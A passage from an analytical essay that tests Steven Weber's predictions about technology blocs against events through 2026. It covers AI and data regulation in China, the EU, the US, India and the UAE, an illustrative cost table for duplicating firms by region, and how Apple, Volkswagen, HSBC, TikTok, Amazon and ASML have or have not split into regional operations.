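Technical standards offer weaker support. The German Marshall Fund's *Technology Standards as Foreign Policy* (2026) urges Japan, the United States and Europe to work together against China in setting international standards for AI, telecommunications and quantum computing. This is a competition for influence over standards that everyone will use, and there would be much less reason for it if each bloc had its own. Chinese, American and European companies still write the 5G mobile standard together, even though several American allies keep the Chinese manufacturer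 Huawei out of their networks.

Weber also expected rules on algorithms alone to give a better map of the economic landscape in 2025 than physical features would. The three main centers do have different approaches. China requires providers of many public AI services to register with the state, the European Union has a broad AI law that sorts uses by risk, and the United States has relied more on state laws and existing regulators. However, other countries have not simply copied the nearest or friendliest center. Of two American allies, Japan passed an AI law without penalties in May 2025, while South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, has more in common with Europe's. A map of these rules would have more than three or four regions, and some borders would separate countries within America's own region.

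The United States and China are now competing to supply AI to other countries. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a program to export complete packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications. Days later, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI cooperation organization and offered to share Chinese technology with developing countries. Countries weighing these offers face a choice like the one between systems that Weber foresaw, but they can often mix the two. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI program released a language model for Southeast Asia built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The program had built earlier versions on models from Google and Meta.

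American companies mix systems too. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees said startups and large firms are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The chairs cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The Record covered the report that month in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

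American companies' use of Chinese models fits poorly with a theory of separate technological regions, but it does not undermine the barrier that matters most to Weber, which is the one around data. A company can run a Chinese model on its own machines without sending any data to China, so the Chinese developer does not get the data that Weber's feedback loop requires. The chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If Congress agrees, it will create another part of the barrier in response to American companies' unrestricted use of Chinese models.

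### Europe, India and the undecided

The European Union comes closest to Weber's third region. In 2015 and again in 2020, its top court struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, ruling that American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. A third arrangement has been in force since 2023. The EU can therefore allow or block data transfers across its border for legal reasons, as Weber said a center must be able to do. But it depends heavily on American cloud services and does not fully control its own technology policy. The Netherlands, where ASML makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines, tightened its export controls in 2023 after pressure from Washington.

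Huq (2025), a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that Europe leads the world in digital regulation. He thinks governments may arrive at similar solutions without following Brussels, and that US–China rivalry will limit agreement to less important questions. If so, Weber was right to expect no single set of global rules, but Europe may be a weaker center than he hoped.

The United Arab Emirates, the first candidate Weber names for a fourth region, has moved toward the United States. In May 2025 the two governments announced a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American companies as partners. This supports his view that a country may follow rules set by a distant power, but counts against his guess that the UAE might start a new bloc.

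India is harder to assign to a bloc, and for now it looks more like a large country bargaining with several blocs than the center of its own. It had already left the RCEP talks when it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, after a deadly border clash. Its 2023 data law lets companies send personal data abroad except to countries that the government restricts. India has also shared its open-source identity software, MOSIP, with countries such as the Philippines. That gives it some influence, but the countries using the software have not adopted India's rules on data.

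Many smaller countries want to do the same. Quah (2026) argues that Southeast Asia cannot restore the old trading system and should aim for one that is "multilateral enough". John Lee is less hopeful. In *For Asia’s Developing Economies, Two Roads Diverge* (Freedom Frequency, 2026), he warns that aging populations and new technology are pushing developing Asian countries toward China's path, though he thinks the United States could still change this. The November chip rule will test how long these countries can avoid choosing, since many of the data centers it affects are in Southeast Asia.

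## The advice to global firms and what firms have done

In chapter 7, Weber advises organizations that want customers in every bloc to build a nearly complete copy of themselves around each great power, which means three copies or possibly four. Each copy would design, make and distribute its own products and keep most of its customers' data inside the region. Specialists would still divide the work and cluster together, as in the GIE, but only within a bloc. For example, Weber says a young consulting firm that hopes to rival McKinsey should open an office in the capital of each anchor power, put every kind of expert in each office, and let the offices work almost as separate businesses.

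A small global center would link the copies by sharing what each one learns with the others, moving capital between them and looking after the brand. Weber thinks brands will matter more because customers can't judge in advance what they are getting. Someone choosing a phone can't work out what years of using Apple's devices and services will be worth, so she relies on the name. Trusting the name also makes her more willing to share her data.

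Relations with governments matter more because governments write the data rules that each copy depends on. Weber's model is the mid-twentieth-century oil company, which worked closely with states. Jobs are one of the main things a firm can offer in return. In 1990 the three big Detroit carmakers employed 1.2 million people and had a combined stock market value of $36 billion. In 2014 the top three American information technology firms employed 137,000 and were worth over $1 trillion.

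The center in this design is meant to spread knowledge, but Weber expects conditions that would make this harder. He predicts that fewer managers will move between regions, that know-how will spread poorly without them, and that local rules will limit where a firm can use its algorithms. His closing advice includes keeping capital spending under control, although building three production systems would raise it. He never estimates what the duplicate systems would cost.

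### Owning the supply chain and giving up patents

Weber forecasts that companies will vertically integrate, owning more stages of production, so that they control the points where data originates. A supermarket's checkout scanner records exactly what each customer buys, while a pretzel maker that supplies the store sees only total orders. If the pretzel bag could report when people eat from it, the pretzel maker would have the better data, and the brewery whose beer goes with the pretzels would want the same. A firm that owns more of the chain gets data from more of its stages. Weber admits that this is partly a hedge by firms that don't yet know which data will be valuable.

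Weber sees this logic in Amazon's purchase of the Whole Foods grocery chain in 2017 and its opening of Amazon Go, a shop without checkouts, in 2018. Amazon still owns Whole Foods, but in January 2026 it said it would close the Go shops. Weber also imagined that Procter & Gamble might buy a washing machine maker, which it has not done. The Chinese carmaker BYD makes its own batteries and many of its own chips, but lower costs and secure supplies explain that at least as well as data does.

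Weber also predicts that many organizations will give up intellectual property rights when this gets them more data. Google's Android, a phone operating system that manufacturers can use for free, fits the prediction, but it came out a decade before the book. Open-weight AI models are newer but don't fit, because their developers get no data from the copies that others run and so must have other motives, such as winning users from rivals.

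Demand for data has also made some owners defend their rights harder. Authors sued Anthropic over pirated books it had collected for AI training, and in September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Weber expected data to make intellectual property less important, but some valuable data, such as books and news articles, is itself intellectual property.

### When a copy pays for itself

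A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not Weber's, shows when his design makes sense. Suppose one complete system of design, production and distribution has fixed costs of $2 billion a year, meaning costs that stay the same however much the firm sells. Three systems cost $6 billion, or $4 billion more than one. Suppose also that $40 billion of the firm's sales would otherwise cross bloc borders. Copying pays if crossing those borders costs more than

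$4 billion / $40 billion = 10 percent

of the value of the sales, counting tariffs, legal compliance and delay. This assumes that the copies avoid all of these border costs and that each is as efficient as the original.

The answer depends heavily on the kind of business, as these invented cases show:

| What the firm copies | Fixed cost of one system | Sales across bloc borders | Border cost at which three copies pay |
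|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at a large manufacturer | $2 billion | $40 billion | 10% |
| Only data storage and customer accounts | $0.2 billion | $40 billion | 1% |
| Everything, at a maker of very complex machines | $5 billion | $20 billion | 50% |
| Everything, at a small exporter | $3 million | $10 million | 60% |

The advice therefore suits firms that have very large sales in each bloc and products they can adapt cheaply, such as cars, packaged food or online services, but it suits firms poorly if they spend most of their money on research they need to do only once. It also suggests that firms will duplicate data systems long before they duplicate laboratories and factories.

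A ban changes the calculation because the firm then loses the sales altogether. In the first case, building a copy is worthwhile if the firm earns more than 10 percent on those $40 billion of sales before paying for the extra systems. A very profitable company will therefore build a copy to stay in a market, while one with thin margins will leave.

Small firms have the hardest time, since they need a minimum set of lawyers, managers and computer systems but have few sales to cover the cost. This weakens the hope of reaching the world that Weber offers "micro-entrepreneurs" on the book's first page. Small firms are more likely to sell through a large platform that has already adapted to each bloc.

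Weber also addresses his advice to nongovernmental organizations (NGOs), but few charities can persuade donors to pay for three head offices. Chinese law is another obstacle. Since 2017 it has required foreign NGOs that want a permanent office in China to find an official Chinese sponsor and register with the police.

### Apple 2025

Weber's most concrete forecast concerns Apple. In chapter 1 he writes that "Apple 2025" will have at least three systems, each with its own design, production and distribution, instead of one that designs in California, builds in China and ships around the globe. In chapter 7 he calls this Apple hypothetical and describes his examples in general as "not precise predictions". But the chapter 1 version includes a date and a number, so it is fair to check.

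Apple manages its sales by region and reports results separately for the Americas, Europe, Greater China, Japan and the rest of Asia Pacific, but it did not build three systems. It sells similar products in all of these regions and counts India as part of Europe, so the divisions have little to do with data rules or complete regional companies.

Apple still leads product design from California, although it has engineers in many countries. In a document filed with Ireland's company registry, Apple (2026) lists research among its activities in Germany, and both research and manufacturing in Ireland. These sites contribute to products that Apple sells worldwide.

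Production has spread out, but it still follows the model of a globally integrated enterprise (GIE). According to Apple's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to US regulators, outside partners do nearly all of its manufacturing, mainly in China, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam. Apple's *People and Environment in Our Supply Chain* (2026) shows workers assembling iPhones in India, the Mac mini in China and the iMac in Ireland, with chips and glass from the United States and components from Vietnam. A self-contained Chinese or American version of Apple would need most of these stages at home.

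The biggest change is in India, which was on course to make 26 percent of the world's iPhones in 2026, up from 6 percent four years earlier, according to Counterpoint Research (Reuters, *India Proposes Extending Tax Breaks For Contract Manufacturing*, 2026). But Indian factories reportedly made 55 million iPhones in 2025 (Business Today, *Ahead of Apple’s September 9 event, seven verified facts*, 2026), far more than Indians buy, and many go to the United States. Assembly also accounts for only a small share of the phone's estimated value (Business Today, *India assembles 1 in 4 iPhones*, 2026). India has therefore become a second place to assemble a global product, and it still depends on parts from elsewhere.

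Tariffs have not yet given Apple much reason to do more. Apple (2026) reported $109.4 billion in revenue for the quarter that ended in June 2026 and said tariff refunds had added about 2 percentage points to its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells. Those refunds were worth roughly $2.2 billion. The 2 percent figure is only loosely comparable with the 10 percent threshold above, because the refunds relate to earlier imports and cover only some tariffs, while the revenue includes sales that never faced a US tariff. Still, a company can absorb a cost of this size, or reduce it by moving assembly, more cheaply than it can duplicate itself twice.

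Weber was more accurate about data. His main evidence was that in February 2018 Apple handed the operation of iCloud in mainland China to a company set up by Guizhou's provincial government. Apple did this to comply with China's cybersecurity law, and the new terms gave both companies access to the data stored there.

AI has deepened this split. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's devices, came out in the United States in October 2024. Outside China, it has used Apple's own models, with OpenAI's ChatGPT handling some harder requests. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini. In China, Apple needed a local partner whose technology met the government's rules. According to Park (2026), *Apple Intelligence Approved in China via Alibaba's Qwen AI*, Apple keeps its interface and features there while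 Alibaba supplies the model behind them.

Chinese approval took a long time. The country's cyberspace regulator registered Apple Intelligence only in July 2026, according to iClarified's *Apple Intelligence Registered for Public Use in China* (2026). The service was still unavailable in mainland China in October, according to Tate's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (2026). At the end of that month, China Daily reported a December launch date in *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026).

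Since 2024 EU law has required Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones in Europe, and Apple has delayed some features there, blaming the same law. But these are changes to a common product. By late 2026 Apple had one worldwide hardware business, a partly separate system for data and AI in China, and special rules for Europe.

### Companies that have divided themselves

Volkswagen comes closer to Weber's design. It has built cars in China with local partners since the 1980s, but for decades German engineers did most of the development. Under a strategy called "In China, for China", it set up a large development center in Hefei and worked with the Chinese carmaker Xpeng on the electronics for its Chinese models. In November 2025 Volkswagen said it could now develop a complete car there, which it had previously been able to do only in Germany. For Western markets it is developing a different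 software system with the American carmaker Rivian.

Volkswagen's Chinese and Western businesses still share an owner, brands and capital. The company chose to separate them mainly because it was losing customers. BYD overtook it as China's best-selling car brand in 2023, and Chinese companies were developing new models faster and more cheaply. Chinese data rules also favor local software, but competition would probably have led Volkswagen to separate the businesses without them, which is a problem for Weber's explanation but not for his advice.

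In October 2024 HSBC, a London-based bank that earns much of its profit in Asia, announced that it would group many of its operations into "Eastern markets", covering Asia-Pacific and the Middle East, and "Western markets", covering continental Europe, the Americas and part of its British business. But it kept one parent company, one brand and one worldwide division for corporate clients. Management chose the change and presented it as a way to simplify the bank and cut costs. In 2023 shareholders had rejected a proposal, backed by the Chinese insurer Ping An, that could have led to the separation of the Asian business.

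HSBC also divides its business by geography. Its Eastern half includes China, Japan and Australia, but Weber places Japan and Australia in America's bloc. The bank makes money by helping clients trade between East and West, so splitting into two self-contained copies of itself would weaken one of its main services.

TikTok's separation was much less voluntary. In 2024 the US Congress passed a law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control of the American business. In January 2026 a joint venture took over US user data, content moderation and the security of the recommendation algorithm. The venture is to retrain the algorithm on American data. The software company Oracle stores the data and owns 15 percent of the venture. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent, along with TikTok's US advertising and online shopping businesses. Americans can still watch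 videos from other countries.

ByteDance already ran a separate app, Douyin, for mainland China, and it is spending heavily to store European users' data in Europe. Together these arrangements resemble Weber's three regions more closely than anything Apple has done. They also fit the cost example, because an online service can separate its data without building new factories, and losing the American market would have been very expensive.

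Amazon has separated parts of its cloud business for different reasons. In China, where the law restricts foreign cloud providers, local companies operate its data centers, an arrangement Weber mentions. In January 2026 Amazon opened a "European Sovereign Cloud" in Germany, with its own staff, billing and user accounts. Amazon says this cloud can keep running if the link to the rest of the world fails. The company was responding to governments and regulated companies that worried about relying on an American supplier, though no EU law required the move.

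The European service still uses Amazon's technology and belongs to Amazon, so American courts may be able to demand data through the parent company. Microsoft has the same difficulty with its European services, and in June 2025 one of its French executives told a Senate inquiry in Paris that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without France's consent. Weber's design does not deal with this problem. The global center that owns all the copies has to be based in some country, so a copy with its own buildings and employees can still be subject to a government outside its bloc.

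ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, remains globally integrated. It assembles its most advanced machines in the Netherlands, using mirrors from Germany, light sources from California and parts from thousands of other suppliers. In 2024 it spent €4.3 billion on research and development. Doing that work separately in three blocs would have added €8.6 billion, about 30 percent of its sales that year.

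Export controls keep ASML's best machines out of China, yet China accounted for more than a third of its 2024 sales. ASML responded by selling China older types of machine rather than building a Chinese ASML. Chinese companies are now trying to develop their own machines. If they succeed, each bloc may get its own supplier, though the Chinese one will compete with ASML rather than be a copy of it.
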